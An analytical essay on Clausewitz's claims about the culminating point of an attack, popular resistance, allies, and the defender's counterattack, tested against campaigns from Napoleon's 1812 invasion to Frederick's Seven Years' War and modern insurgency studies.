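Clausewitz's main example is Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812. In chapter 25 he says the French center, the main army under Napoleon, had 250,000 men at Vitebsk, 182,000 at Smolensk and 130,000 at Borodino, more than 400 miles from the frontier. It had lost 120,000 men, or 48 percent, before the battle of Borodino began. Napoleon had started with more than twice as many men as the Russians, but at Borodino the two armies were about equal in size. He won the battle and took Moscow a week later, but by then the Russians had the larger army.

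In chapter 8 of the same book, Clausewitz starts his count earlier in the campaign, with 300,000 men, of whom about 90,000 reached Moscow. Napoleon had detached no more than 13,000, which leaves a loss of 197,000. Clausewitz attributes less than a third of that to battle. By his count, more than 131,000 men were lost to hunger, sickness, exhaustion and desertion before winter.

Clausewitz's figures don't always agree. Napoleon has 182,000 men at Smolensk on one page of chapter 25 and 160,000 a few pages later. In Book VIII, the whole invading force is 500,000 in one passage and 600,000 in another. Modern estimates of the total also vary, from about 450,000 for the first wave to more than 600,000 with later reinforcements. Most estimates for Borodino range from just over 100,000 to 135,000, and those for the army that entered Moscow are usually a little under 100,000. Clausewitz's figures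 for these later stages are close to the modern ones, and by any of these counts the army shrank enough to be in trouble.

Hunger and sickness seem to have shrunk Napoleon's main army far more than the garrisons and sieges that Clausewitz puts a lot of weight on. Only 13,000 of the men missing from the main army at Moscow, or 6 percent, had been detached. Napoleon had separate forces to guard his flanks and rear.

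The Russians hadn't planned much of this. According to Clausewitz, they retreated so far because each time they were about to fight, they decided they were still too weak. The campaign is good evidence that distance can wear down an army, but weaker evidence that a general can cause this on purpose.

### What the invader gains

Chapter 22 lists the ways an invader also gets stronger by winning. The beaten army usually loses more men than the victor and also loses its depots. The provinces the defender has lost now feed the invader's troops. Parts of the country that the invader cuts off from the rest soon stop contributing to the war. The defender's allies may desert him, and his people may lose heart.

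Some of the invader's gains take time to matter. Clausewitz says that lost provinces hardly count until the invader has a quarter or a third of the country behind him, whereas each garrison he leaves reduces his army immediately. Other effects can go either way. The small allies of a defeated great power tend to abandon it, but stronger states often step in to save a small one that is about to disappear. A defeated people may stop fighting or rush to take up arms.

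An advance leaves the invader better or worse off depending on how it changes his strength relative to the defender's. Suppose he starts with 100,000 men against 60,000 and loses 8,000 for every fifty miles he advances. If the defender retreats unbeaten and gains 2,000 recruits over each fifty miles, both armies have 68,000 men after two hundred miles.

Now suppose that the invader first wins a battle in which he loses 10,000 men and the defender loses 20,000, and that the beaten army then loses 8,000 men every fifty miles through capture and desertion. After two hundred miles the invader has 58,000 men, fewer than in the first case, but the defender has only 8,000. The invader's relative strength grows as long as he loses a smaller share of his army than the defender loses of his.

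Clausewitz thinks an advancing attacker's losses usually outweigh its gains. A few attacks lead straight to peace, but most reach a point where the remaining forces are "just sufficient to maintain a defensive, and to wait for peace." He calls this the culminating point of the attack. If the attacker goes beyond it, the reaction is usually much more violent than the original blow.

Clausewitz also writes of a culminating point of victory, but never explains how it differs from the culminating point of the attack. In *Clausewitz and the Culmination Point of Victory*, the German colonel von Kirchbach (1989) suggests that the attack's culminating point concerns a campaign and the forces at hand, while that of victory concerns a whole war and everything a nation or alliance can eventually put into it. He admits that he can't prove Clausewitz meant this, but the distinction is useful because a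 side can still win the war even if its army runs out of strength in one campaign.

### Why some generals go too far

An invader is often in the greatest danger of a reverse just when he stops advancing. Clausewitz himself asks why, since if defense is the stronger form of war, an invader still strong enough to advance should be more than strong enough to stop and hold what he has.

Clausewitz argues that every attack that doesn't lead to peace must end in a defense, and that this defense is a poor one. He credits the ordinary defender with four advantages: the ground, a prepared theater of war, the support of the people, and waiting. An invader who halts deep in enemy country can still use the ground, but he has had little time to study or prepare it. His fortresses and depots are far away, and the people are against him. Waiting helps him less than it would at home, because the loss of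 a province gives the enemy a strong reason to act. Clausewitz says that Daun left Frederick in peace in Silesia and Saxony but would never have done so in Bohemia, which was Austrian.

Most of the advantages Clausewitz lists belong to someone who defends at home, which limits what he can claim for defense "in itself." Frederick had some of them in Silesia soon after he seized it, partly because it bordered his own lands, but Napoleon had almost none in Moscow.

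A general may also fail to stop because he has set his mind on a goal. His army keeps marching while he takes in the reasons against going on. His soldiers' high spirits after a success hide how tired they are. Clausewitz compares the attacker to a horse pulling a load uphill, which finds it easier to keep going than to stop.

A defender who goes over to the attack can weaken in the same way. Vego (2000), in *Operational Overreach and the Culmination Point*, describes how the Soviets, who had been invaded, went on the offensive in southern Russia in early 1943 after the German defeat at Stalingrad. They pursued the Germans along a 750-mile front and in places to a depth of 435 miles. Stalin and his generals were sure the enemy was retreating, so they kept worn-out divisions moving and held no large reserves. The Germans then successfully counterattacked the thinned-out spearheads.

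Clausewitz says that most generals stop too early because the responsibility frightens them, and that those who go too far are bold and enterprising.

Clausewitz sees superior strength as a means, so he thinks a general should use the last of it if that will defeat the enemy. He defends Napoleon's advance on Moscow on these grounds in Book VIII. He argues that Russia was too large for any European army to occupy, so Napoleon's only chance was to shock Tsar Alexander into making peace, and for that he had to reach Moscow. Many critics thought Napoleon should have halted in Lithuania, but Clausewitz replies that they would then have accused him of losing his nerve. He does blame Napoleon for starting late, wasting lives in battle, neglecting his supplies and staying too long in Moscow.

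This defense is fair but limited, and it changes what the example proves. If Napoleon's only real hope was that Alexander would give in, the shrinking of the French-led army explains the scale of Napoleon's failure better than its cause.

### Attacks that won in time

Some attackers win before they run out of strength. In autumn 1805 Napoleon surrounded an Austrian army at Ulm, took Vienna, and beat the Austrians and Russians at Austerlitz on December 2. Austria made peace later that month. In 1806, after Jena and Auerstedt, he chased the remains of the Prussian army across the country while one fortress after another surrendered almost without a fight. In May 1940 German tanks reached the English Channel ten days after the invasion began and cut off many of the best Allied divisions in the north. France signed an armistice about a month later.

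The attackers in these campaigns had tired troops and long, exposed flanks, much as Clausewitz would expect, but their opponents were falling apart faster. Clausewitz knew that Napoleon had won wars this way. He argues in Book II that the victories of 1805, 1807 and 1809 would probably have led to catastrophes like the one in 1812 if the defeated rulers had refused to make peace.

That is hard to check, but the war with Prussia offers a partial test. The Prussian king lost most of his country in 1806 and fought on with Russian help. Napoleon's army spent a miserable winter in Poland and fought a bloody, indecisive battle at Eylau in February 1807, but it didn't collapse. Napoleon brought up more troops, won at Friedland in June and got his peace. An attacker with enough reserves can apparently survive a defender's refusal to make peace, at least in Poland and East Prussia rather than around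 Moscow.

Conquerors can also grow stronger by using what they take. Germany occupied the Czech lands in March 1939 without a battle, and fourteen months later three of its ten armored divisions in the attack on France relied heavily on Czech-built tanks. Roughly half of the army that Napoleon led into Russia came from outside France, much of it from states he had beaten or brought under his control. But he could also lose such gains. Prussia sent a corps with him in 1812 and was fighting against him by the following spring.

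Clausewitz rejects the idea that an attacker gains by pausing, since the enemy rests and recruits too. He says that nobody who wants to cross a wide ditch jumps half of it first. This is a good objection to pausing in the middle of a war against a single enemy. It is weaker against a conqueror who takes one country and uses the pause before attacking the next to absorb its resources, as the Germans did with Czech arms. Even then, the next victim can use the time as well, as Britain and France did by rearming.

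An attack is most likely to gain strength if the attacker destroys or cuts off the main enemy army early, before he has marched far. It helps if he can immediately use what he captures, such as grain, fuel or weapons his men know how to operate, and if the conquered people stay quiet enough for small garrisons to hold them. He also needs outside powers to stay away or be weak enough for him to beat. When Napoleon invaded Russia in 1812, the Russian army escaped, the country along the road had little left to eat, and the people were hostile. In 1806 he had much more success against the main enemy army and in living off what he captured, and he was strong enough to deal with the Russians when they intervened.

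### Can a general see the point coming?

Clausewitz says that a general mostly has to guess whether the enemy's army will resist harder after the first blow or collapse, and whether other states will be frightened or take up arms. Vego adds that culmination is easier to recognize in a single engagement than in a campaign or a war, where many more things affect it.

In the summer of 1942 Rommel's German and Italian army drove the British back into Egypt, as far as El Alamein. By Vego's figures, Rommel had 26 working tanks at the start of July, and his supply line was about 1,600 miles long, while the British line was roughly 100 miles. On July 3 he ordered his men to dig in. After several days of rest he attacked again, failed, and used up men and equipment he badly needed in the autumn. Vego thinks neither side recognized the culminating point, although there were signs of it.

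In the Franco-Prussian War of 1870–71, by Vego's account, the Germans reached a culminating point twice and still won. In September 1870 almost half of their army was tied down around Paris and the fortress of Metz while the French raised new armies in the south. Then Metz surrendered, which freed the besiegers to move. By mid-December the Germans again had too few troops to follow up their victories, but the French couldn't take advantage of it. A culminating point helps the defender only if he notices it and has an army ready to use it.

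Saying that an attack failed because it passed its culminating point is circular if the only evidence is that it failed. Vego avoids this for 1870 by inferring the culminating point from the shortage of German troops rather than from the outcome. He also mentions that the strategist Colin Gray doubted whether the concept was very useful. It is useful mainly to someone who can say beforehand what would count as reaching the point.

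Staff officers can do part of the calculation in advance by counting trucks, rations, replacements and the garrisons a route will require. In July 1942, for example, people could count Rommel's tanks and measure his supply lines. In *The Theory of the Culminating Point*, Spišák (2009) urges planners to locate both sides' culminating points as accurately as possible before a major operation, but grants that the time and place are hard to determine.

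A government's reaction is much harder to estimate. By Clausewitz's figures, Napoleon had lost more than a quarter of his main army between Vitebsk and Smolensk, so he had good reason to know that it was shrinking. But he couldn't know whether Alexander would make peace once Moscow fell, as the tsar had done five years earlier after Friedland.

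## What do the people and allies add to a defense?

An attacker can rarely predict whether the people he invades will take up arms or whether other states will help them. Clausewitz thinks that popular resistance and foreign help usually favor the defender. In chapter 6 of Book VI he lists both among the means of defense, though he adds that not every defender has all of these means.

### From obedience to armed resistance

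The people help a defending army first by obeying their own government. A farmer hands over oats to its army because he has always given officials what they demanded, and because the law will punish him if he refuses. To get the same oats, an invader has to send soldiers to the farm. Clausewitz says one inhabitant usually matters no more than a drop of water in a river, but an army needs oats from thousands of farms, and the soldiers who collect them can't fight while they do it.

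Clausewitz attaches particular importance to the information that the people give the defender. He means the small things an army needs to know every day, such as whether a ford is passable or whether cavalry came through the village last night, more than the great secrets a paid spy might bring. People on good terms with the defender tell him these things, while the invader has to find them out for himself.

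A government can also raise a militia, a force of part-time soldiers drawn from the population. Clausewitz grants that a militia can fight abroad, and that Prussia's militia was almost part of the standing army. But he thinks that the more a militia resembles a regular army, the more it loses its own advantage, which is that it has no fixed size and can keep growing as long as people are willing to join.

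In the extreme case, the people fight much of the war themselves, as they did in Spain after Napoleon put his brother on the Spanish throne in 1808. Clausewitz regards this as a new power in war, not just more help for the army.

Clausewitz had wanted a rising of this kind in Prussia. According to Scheipers's *‘The most beautiful of wars’* (2016), he lectured on small wars in Berlin in 1810 and 1811, and in February 1812 he wrote a memorandum planning an insurrection against the French. Armed civilians were to avoid large battles, cut off the enemy's supplies and stop him from living off the country. Clausewitz expected the French to respond with great cruelty and urged the Prussians to outdo them. The title phrase comes from an 1809 letter in which Clausewitz applied it to a people fighting on its own land for its freedom.

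The Prussian king ordered a general insurrection in 1813, but nobody carried out the order, and within months he had weakened it almost to nothing.

### How a rising wears down an army

In chapter 26 of Book VI, Clausewitz compares armed resistance by the people to evaporation, which happens at the surface. An army of 60,000 men massed on one road gives peasants little to attack. When it spreads out to hold towns and collect food, they can attack it in hundreds of places.

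Suppose those 60,000 men occupy a region with 100 towns and put 200 men in each. That leaves 40,000 to face a defending army of 35,000. Then bands of 300 peasants begin to overwhelm the garrisons one at a time. If the invader doubles every garrison, he has only 20,000 men for the field, and the defending army outnumbers them. If he gives up half the towns, he can double the remaining garrisons and keep his 40,000, but he loses the food and roads that the other towns controlled. The peasants can force this choice on him without fighting his main army.

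Clausewitz wants armed civilians to avoid the invader's main army and only harass its edges. They should first rise in provinces to the side of the invader's route, where he has few troops. Their success encourages neighboring districts, and the revolt spreads like fire through heather until it reaches the roads that supply him. When he sends a column against them, they scatter without needing a plan and may reappear behind the column a few hours later.

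Armed peasants are bad at holding ground. They attack eagerly but lack the composure for a long fight, and heavy losses soon discourage them. They can delay the enemy at a river crossing or a mountain pass, but once he breaks through they should disperse instead of making a last stand. If they gather in one large body, the enemy will send enough troops to crush it, and everyone else will think the cause is lost.

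Some of the armed inhabitants have to gather into stronger bands, though, or the invader's larger garrisons will be safe. Clausewitz puts these bands on the invader's flanks and gives them small detachments of regular soldiers, whose presence encourages other inhabitants to join. Too many regulars would attract enemy troops and use up the district's food, and the inhabitants would leave the fighting to the regulars.

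Clausewitz thinks a popular uprising could drive out an invader by itself only in a country larger than any in Europe except Russia, or against an army far too small for the country it had invaded. Otherwise he calls the idea a phantom, and he assumes that a regular army is fighting nearby. The invader then can't scatter all his men to hunt rebels without exposing them to attack by the army, or mass them all against the army without losing his supplies to the rebels. Clausewitz had been more hopeful in the memorandum of 1812, where, according to Scheipers, he thought a general insurrection could be more decisive than "the dubious fortune of battles."

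Spain supports the later and more cautious view. Masséna's army was only a small part of the more than 300,000 men France had in Spain and Portugal in 1810. Most of the others were holding provinces, guarding roads or fighting the remaining Spanish armies, which is largely why Wellington never had to face them all at once. But Wellington's army, rather than the guerrillas, did most to expel the French, with a decisive victory at Vitoria in June 1813, after Napoleon had withdrawn troops for his wars farther east. Because the Spaniards had the help of that army, as well as British money and weapons, the war can't show what a people could do alone.

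### The five conditions

Clausewitz gives five conditions for a people's war to be effective. The war must take place in the interior of the country, a single catastrophe must not decide it, and the theater of war must be large. The national character also has to suit this kind of fighting, and the land has to be difficult to cross.

At the frontier, the invader's army is still concentrated and close to its own depots, so peasants there would find few isolated posts and no long supply line to attack.

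A rising also needs time, because raids won't have harmed the invader much if the war ends when the army loses a battle or the capital falls. Whether it gets that time depends partly on the defending government, which can decide to continue the war. Clausewitz insists that no state should believe its existence depends on one battle. After a defeat it should withdraw the army into the interior, arm the people, and strike again when sieges and garrisons have weakened the invader. He scorns governments that think only of peace after losing a great battle. He had seen one such response himself after Jena, when the governor of Berlin put up a notice telling the inhabitants that their first duty was to keep calm.

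In a small area, the invader can keep a strong garrison everywhere. If the invented region had 20 towns instead of 100, he could put 400 men in each and use only 8,000 of his 60,000.

National character is the weakest of Clausewitz's five conditions for an effective popular uprising. If the people won't take risks, the invader can send his wagons without escorts and the uprising fails. But Clausewitz says little about how to recognize a suitable people in advance, except that poor people used to hard work and privation usually show more vigor. If the only evidence of a suitable character is that the people rose, the condition doesn't explain why they did.

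Clausewitz counts mountains, woods and marshes as suitable land for a popular uprising, along with farmland where the houses stand far apart, as in Westphalia. In open country, an invader's cavalry can catch peasants as they scatter. In a village, the invader can quarter soldiers on the most troublesome families or burn their houses, which is harder when families live far apart on bad roads.

Clausewitz's 1812 memorandum used the Vendée and the Tyrol as models alongside Spain, but both risings failed. In the Vendée, in western France, peasants rebelled against the revolutionary government in 1793. They formed armies of tens of thousands and fought pitched battles. That December, government troops destroyed their main army at Le Mans and Savenay. The Tyroleans rose in 1809 against Napoleon's ally Bavaria and several times drove out Bavarian and French troops. But Austria, which had been fighting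 Napoleon, made peace in October, and this freed enough of his troops to put down the revolt.

Both failures illustrate the rules in chapter 26. The Vendéans gathered into a large force that the enemy could crush, and the Tyroleans lost the support of the regular army. But Clausewitz knew about both cases before he wrote the rules, so they are a weak test of them.

### Have later risings succeeded?

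Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, examined 197 conflicts between 1800 and 1998 in which one side was at least ten times as powerful as the other. The weaker side won nearly a third of them, and it won more often as time went on. The French Ministry of Defence's *Fiche de lecture* (2013), a reading note on Arreguín-Toft's later book, gives the figures by half-century:

| Period | Conflicts | Won by the weaker side |
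|---|---|---|
| 1800–1849 | 34 | 11.8% |
| 1850–1899 | 78 | 20.5% |
| 1900–1949 | 43 | 34.9% |
| 1950–1999 | 43 | 51.2% |

Arreguín-Toft attributes the change to strategy. Strong states prepared to destroy an enemy army in battle, while their weaker opponents learned to avoid battle and prolong the war until the stronger country's public wanted to quit. The weaker side's strategy resembles Clausewitz's advice to armed peasants. But the figures include conventional wars and revolts against home governments, so many of the weaker sides were not invaded peoples.

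In *Rage against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) provide a closer test, using 286 insurgencies from 1800 to 2005. In each, rebels used guerrilla methods, at least 1,000 people died in battle, and each side suffered at least 100 casualties. They counted a war as a win for the state only if the state destroyed the rebel organization or made no political concessions. Before the First World War, great powers won 81 percent of these wars and other states won 80 percent. Afterward, great powers won 40 percent and other states 33 percent.

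Clausewitz called people's war in civilized Europe a phenomenon of the nineteenth century. Guerrillas seldom beat a state in that century, though most of the wars in these figures took place outside Europe.

Lyall and Wilson also estimate that, after 1917, being a foreign occupier reduced a state's chance of winning by 59 percent, other things equal. This is roughly what Clausewitz would expect, since an occupier is an invader who has stayed. But they found no such effect in the earlier period, which includes his lifetime. The later effect also shrank and was no longer statistically significant when they allowed for countries with unusually good or bad records.

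One study found no sign that rough terrain helps rebels win. This counts somewhat against Clausewitz's fifth condition, that the country be rough and inaccessible, but the study measured terrain by altitude, which misses marshes, woods and scattered farms. Governments may also crush risings in open country so quickly that few reach the 1,000 deaths needed to be counted.

Foreign help made a large difference in both periods. After 1917, rebels who had both foreign aid and a refuge in a neighboring country cut the state's chance of winning by an estimated 87 percent. The size of the effect is very uncertain, since the margin of error includes reductions of more than 100 percent, which are impossible. But the state's chance of winning fell in all of the published checks, which is consistent with the history of Spain. Because an invaded people does much better with a friendly power behind it,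 the people and allies are hard to treat as separate advantages.

Lyall and Wilson think states began to lose to insurgents because their armies came to rely on vehicles. An army that took its food from villagers had to deal with them constantly, so it learned whom it could trust or punish. An army that brings its own fuel and rations learns much less. They compare two American divisions in northern Iraq in 2003–04. One had 20,000 soldiers and few armored vehicles, and sent out 200 to 250 patrols a day, mostly on foot. The other belonged to a task force of 35,000 that averaged 169 patrols a day, mostly in vehicles. This second division learned less and had less success against the insurgents.

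This is consistent with Clausewitz's view that local information is valuable, but it also shows that an invader can get some of it by walking around and talking to people. The comparison is only suggestive, since it covers two divisions in different places and draws on military records and a survey of 25 soldiers and marines.

MacDonald (2013) disagrees about the cause in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, arguing that the politics around these wars changed more than the wars themselves. According to a summary by START, a terrorism research center at the University of Maryland, he found that colonial governments were significantly more likely to lose after 1918, when colonial rule was losing its legitimacy. If he is right, the value of a people's resistance depends heavily on political circumstances, so it would be a poor reason for calling defense stronger in every period.

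### Why would other states help?

An attacker can have allies too, so Clausewitz distinguishes ordinary allies from states that have their own interest in the defender's survival. He thinks the defender can expect more of the second kind. The interests of European states are so entangled that any large change hurts several of them. If one state conquers its neighbor, a third acquires a dangerous border and a fourth loses a trading partner. Most states therefore have more reason to preserve the existing order than to help someone overturn it.

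Clausewitz calls this a tendency, which other forces can overcome. His evidence is that Europe had remained divided into separate states for more than a thousand years. Without a general interest in keeping things as they were, he argues, those states would have merged into one.

But mountains, seas, bad roads and the other advantages of defense could also have kept Europe divided. And although Europe remained divided into many states, not every state survived. During Clausewitz's lifetime, the several hundred territories of the Holy Roman Empire, which covered most of Germany, became about forty.

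The argument also leaves out what an attacker can offer allies. He can promise them a share of the defender's land, while the defender has to reward help with what he already owns.

### Poland

That is what happened to Poland, which Russia, Prussia and Austria divided among themselves in three steps between 1772 and 1795. Clausewitz knew that people who ridiculed the balance of power always brought up this case. He concedes that a state of eight million people disappeared and no other European state fought to prevent it.

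Clausewitz replies that a single case, however striking, doesn't refute a general truth. He then denies that Poland was really a European state. He calls it a "Tartar state" whose leading men were too unruly and frivolous to reform it, and says foreign armies had used it as a public road for a century. In his view, other countries couldn't protect it forever. He argues that if Poland had been able to defend itself, the three powers would not have partitioned it so readily, and France, Sweden and Turkey could have done more to save it.

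The point about self-defense is reasonable, because foreign armies take months to arrive and can't save a state that has already collapsed. It also implies that states able to hold out will receive help more often than states that can't, which evidence could contradict.

The remark about Tartars is prejudiced, and it weakens the argument. If Clausewitz can decide after the fact that an abandoned state wasn't truly European, no abandoned state can count as evidence against him. He treats other failures much the same way, as "irregularities" in the life of the whole.

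The more reasonable version doesn't fit Poland very well either. In 1791 the Poles adopted a constitution meant to strengthen their government. Russia invaded the next year, and Prussia, which had signed a defensive alliance with Poland in 1790, refused to help and then took part in the second partition. In 1794 Tadeusz Kościuszko led a rising against Russia and Prussia that included peasants armed with scythes and lasted for months, but no foreign army came to help. Clausewitz could say that Poland was still too weak to be worth helping, but it was weak partly because Russia had spent decades keeping it that way.

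### Do states unite against a strong one?

Modern scholars have mostly asked whether states balance, meaning that they arm or form alliances against a power that threatens to dominate them. Clausewitz's question is slightly different, since he compares the help defenders get with the help attackers get. But if states rarely balance, a defender facing a very strong attacker has less reason to expect rescue.

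*History vs. Neo-realism* (Elman, Elman and Schroeder, 1995) is an exchange about how threatened states behave. Schroeder, a historian, had reviewed three centuries of European history and found that such states often stayed out of the way, made a deal with the stronger side or joined it. After Peter the Great defeated Sweden, for example, smaller powers joined Russia mainly to get a share of the Swedish empire. The Elmans, both political scientists, accept that states balance against stronger powers less than the leading theory predicts. But they argue that the theory allows for failures to balance, and that the broader school it belongs to also allows for hiding and joining the stronger side. Schroeder answers that they have protected the theory from historical evidence by making it useless for explaining history. The same complaint applies to Clausewitz's treatment of Poland.

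Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010) is more favorable to Clausewitz. It finds that over five centuries, European states often formed coalitions against a power that threatened to dominate the continent. Coalitions against the leading sea power were much less common, and more states allied with it than against it. Levy and Thompson argue that this is because sea powers want markets more than they want other great powers' territory. Clausewitz's standard attacker wants territory, so this evidence suggests that other European states would tend to resist him.

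Europe may be unusual, however. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) studied systems of states across more than two thousand years, most of them outside modern Europe, and found no general tendency toward balance. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals by 221 BC. In *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009), a post on the blog Duck of Minerva, a scholar who had reviewed four books on the subject concludes that the evidence rules out the stronger versions of the theory, though a weak version might hold.

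These studies miss cases that would support Clausewitz. A ruler who expects his neighbor's friends to intervene may never attack, and lists of wars and rescues leave out attacks that were never made. The attacks that do happen will tend to be against states that looked friendless, as Poland did.

A defender may have to survive the first attack before help arrives. Austria and Prussia sent troops into Russia with Napoleon in 1812 and turned against him the next year, but only after his army had retreated from Russia.

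## Why must a defense end in a counterattack?

By the end of 1812 the Russians had driven Napoleon out of their country, and they could have stopped at the border. Kutuzov, their commander, was reluctant to go farther. Clausewitz thinks the French disaster was so great that Russia would have been safe from another invasion for a long time even if its army had never counterattacked. Tsar Alexander pressed on anyway, and in March 1814 his troops entered Paris.

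Clausewitz's theory supports the tsar's position. A defender who has beaten off an attack and is strong enough to strike back should do so, because otherwise he has suffered losses to win and gained nothing new.

### What it costs only to keep

Suppose two states can each support 50,000 men, and one invades the other every summer to take a border province that supports 5,000 of the defender's men. If the invader wins, he can support 55,000 men and the defender 45,000. If the defender wins, both can still support 50,000, and he has to win again next summer. He can do no better than keep what he has, and a single loss leaves him weaker every summer after that.

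Defense has a negative aim, which means it can preserve what a side holds but can't gain anything more. In Book VIII, Clausewitz adds that a side that conquers a province can keep it in the peace talks or trade it for something else. He therefore advises a side to defend only while it is weak, and to attack once a successful defense has made it strong enough.

Even Frederick the Great relied partly on conquered land while defending himself. He held most of Saxony for nearly the whole Seven Years' War and took money, food and recruits from it. Clausewitz says holding Saxony strengthened Frederick's army because the province fitted so well with his own lands.

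### Two reasons to strike back

In chapter 5 of Book VI, Clausewitz calls a swift turn to the offensive "the flashing sword of vengeance" and the most brilliant point of the defense. He thinks anyone who doesn't plan for it from the start will never understand why defense is superior. In chapter 8 he adds that the idea of revenge must underlie every defense, and that driving the enemy out is not a natural place to stop.

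Clausewitz's claim that a defense must end in a counterattack is partly a matter of definition. In *Nature of the Strategical Attack*, the second chapter of Book VII, he argues that nobody can conceive of a defense without a return blow, whereas an attack is complete in itself. But by his own account, soldiers who fire from their position are already returning the blow, so it doesn't follow that they must march into the enemy's country afterward. He partly admits this just after his remark about revenge, where he says that whether repelling the attack is enough depends on the circumstances.

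Clausewitz has two practical reasons for the counterattack, though he tends to run them together. The first is that a beaten enemy whose army is still intact can come back. In June 1757 Daun defeated Frederick at Kolin, in Bohemia, from a strong defensive position. Daun let Frederick leave the field with only 18,000 men, though Clausewitz thinks a more energetic pursuit might have made this one of the most brilliant victories in military history. Within six months Frederick had beaten the French at Rossbach and a much larger Austrian army at Leuthen. The Austrians did go over to the attack in the meantime by invading Silesia, but they had given Frederick time to recover.

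Even a defender who parries very well is more likely to be beaten the more times the enemy attacks. If each attack has a one-in-five chance of succeeding, he will survive five attacks only about a third of the time.

The other reason is that a purely defensive war gives the attacker little reason to end it. When his attack fails he goes home, and nobody threatens anything he owns. Athens had this trouble in its war with Sparta, beginning in 431 BC. As Klauss (2026) recounts in *On Defense and Offense*, the Athenian leader Pericles kept his people behind the city's walls, avoided battle on land and sent the fleet to raid the enemy's coast. The Spartans ravaged the countryside, a plague broke out in the crowded city, and when Athens offered peace, Sparta turned it down. Athens then became more aggressive, and in 425 BC its forces captured nearly 300 men on the island of Sphacteria, about 120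 of them full Spartan citizens. The Athenians threatened to kill the prisoners if the Spartans invaded again, and the yearly invasions stopped.

Athens had given Sparta a reason to negotiate, but Sparta's army was almost untouched and could still return, as it did years later. To prevent a return, the defender has to wreck the enemy's army or his means of rebuilding it. Taking something the enemy badly wants back may be enough to make him negotiate, and even a fairly weak defender can sometimes do that.

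Clausewitz notes that a defender has the advantages of the stronger form only as long as he is content to keep what he has. Once he counterattacks into the enemy's country, he takes on the attacker's problems of a long supply line and hostile villagers. In the autumn of 1950, United Nations forces under American command drove the North Korean invaders out of South Korea and went on toward the Chinese border. China intervened and threw them back, and the war ended in 1953 close to where it had started. *Clausewitz as Counterpuncher* (Chiabotti, 2018) lists Korea among the wars that show the power of the strategic counteroffensive. The first part of the counteroffensive, which saved South Korea, supports that claim, but the advance into the North was a disaster.

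### Can holding out be enough?

If the attacker will give up by himself, the defender has no need to force him. Clausewitz is hopeful in Book I that exhaustion will make the attacker give up, but he is skeptical of this in Book VIII.

In chapter 2 of Book I, Clausewitz argues that the value of the attacker's object determines how much his government will sacrifice for it, and for how long, because war isn't an act of blind passion. Once the effort exceeds the value of the object, the government should give it up and make peace. The defender can increase the effort required by making the war last. He aims at as little as possible to save his strength, and makes up for the smaller effect of each blow by fighting for longer. He still has to destroy enough of the attacker's force to make him stop. This works only if the advantage of defending is large enough to offset the attacker's numbers.

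After rejecting exhaustion as a general aim, Clausewitz considers the defender's other options in chapter 8 of Book VIII. A defender too weak to strike back can only delay and hope for a political change, such as a new ally or a quarrel among his enemies. A stronger one can plan a counterattack from the beginning and make it more effective by letting the invader come deep into the country. Clausewitz thinks the Russians might have beaten Napoleon at their frontier in 1812 if they had been able to hold it, but that his defeat would have been much less complete.

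A numerical example makes the two chapters look less contradictory. Suppose each failed assault loses the attacker 5,000 men and the defender, who starts with 30,000, loses 3,000. If the attacker thinks the province is worth 20,000 men, he will quit after four assaults, and the defender will have 18,000 left. If he thinks it is worth 100,000, he will accept twenty failed assaults, but the defender will have nobody left after ten. Book I describes the first attacker, and Book VIII warns against counting on the attacker to be like him.

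So the passages mostly cover different political aims, and the attacker's aim is the one that matters. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Annihilation vs. Attrition*, the German historian Hans Delbrück made a similar distinction in 1920, connecting a strategy of annihilation with wars to overthrow the enemy and a strategy of attrition with wars meant to end in an acceptable negotiated peace. Clausewitz thought limited wars were common. In *Defence of a Theatre of War*, chapter 28 of Book VI, he observes that most wars look more like two sides watching each other than a fight to the death.

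Books I and VIII still disagree about the stronger side that tires and makes peace. Book VIII blames the peace on indecision, but by Book I's reasoning, a government is sensible to stop fighting for a province once the effort exceeds the province's value. Book I is more convincing because, although the balance of losses may favor the larger army, its government can lose interest long before the army is used up.

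Holding out is still risky because it depends on the enemy's motives, which can change during a war. Clausewitz warns in Book I that a general who hopes to avoid a bloody, decisive battle must keep watching his enemy, or he may end up facing a sharp sword with a dress sword.

### Frederick's last three years

In the first chapter of Book VI, Clausewitz raises the hardest case against his own claim that a defense must end in a counterattack. He says that Frederick had no thought of an offensive in the last three years of the Seven Years' War, and that even his earlier attacks were mainly a way of defending himself. Yet Frederick ended the war with all his territory.

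Clausewitz had long admired Frederick's caution. According to Klauss, Clausewitz defended the king as early as 1808 against the Swiss theorist Jomini, who thought Frederick should have been more aggressive.

According to Clausewitz, Frederick learned caution from failure. He invaded Bohemia in 1757 and had to leave. In 1758 he tried to take the Austrian fortress of Olmütz, mainly so that the Austrians would spend a year or two retaking it, and failed again. After that he found that he lost too much even in victory. He stayed in Saxony and Silesia, moved troops quickly to whichever point was in danger, fought only when he couldn't avoid it, and wrote to a friend that he was waiting impatiently for winter quarters.

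Clausewitz replies that the moment for a counterstroke against Austria had not arrived before the war ended. In his view, the Austrians made peace because they saw that they couldn't cope with Frederick on their own and would probably lose more land if they relaxed their efforts at all. He concludes that the prospect of a counterstroke helped bring about the peace, even though Frederick never launched one.

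This is Clausewitz's second explanation of the same peace. In Book I, he attributed it to the war's toll on Frederick's enemies. Both explanations could be true, but they support different theories. If the toll was enough to bring peace, Frederick didn't need the threat of a counterattack.

Storring (2024), in *A Prussian Strategy for Wars of Attrition*, gives some support to each. He argues that Prussia won the war on the defensive. Frederick's brother, Prince Henry, spread a smaller army over a wide area, held carefully chosen positions, and kept the enemy off balance with raids and quick movements. The Austrians took years to get through the mountains on Prussia's southern border, and by then they were nearly bankrupt. The Russian empress Elizabeth died in 1762, and her successor, Peter III, admired Frederick so much that he changed sides and sent him troops. In Book VIII, Clausewitz advises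 a weak defender to wait for this kind of political rescue.

Then the Prussians attacked. Frederick recaptured the fortress of Schweidnitz in October 1762, and on October 29 Henry surprised the Austrians and their German allies at Freiberg and took a post they needed to hold the mountains. Austria made peace in February 1763. So Clausewitz is wrong to describe all three years as purely defensive, but the correction partly supports his argument, because the defender struck back once the balance shifted.

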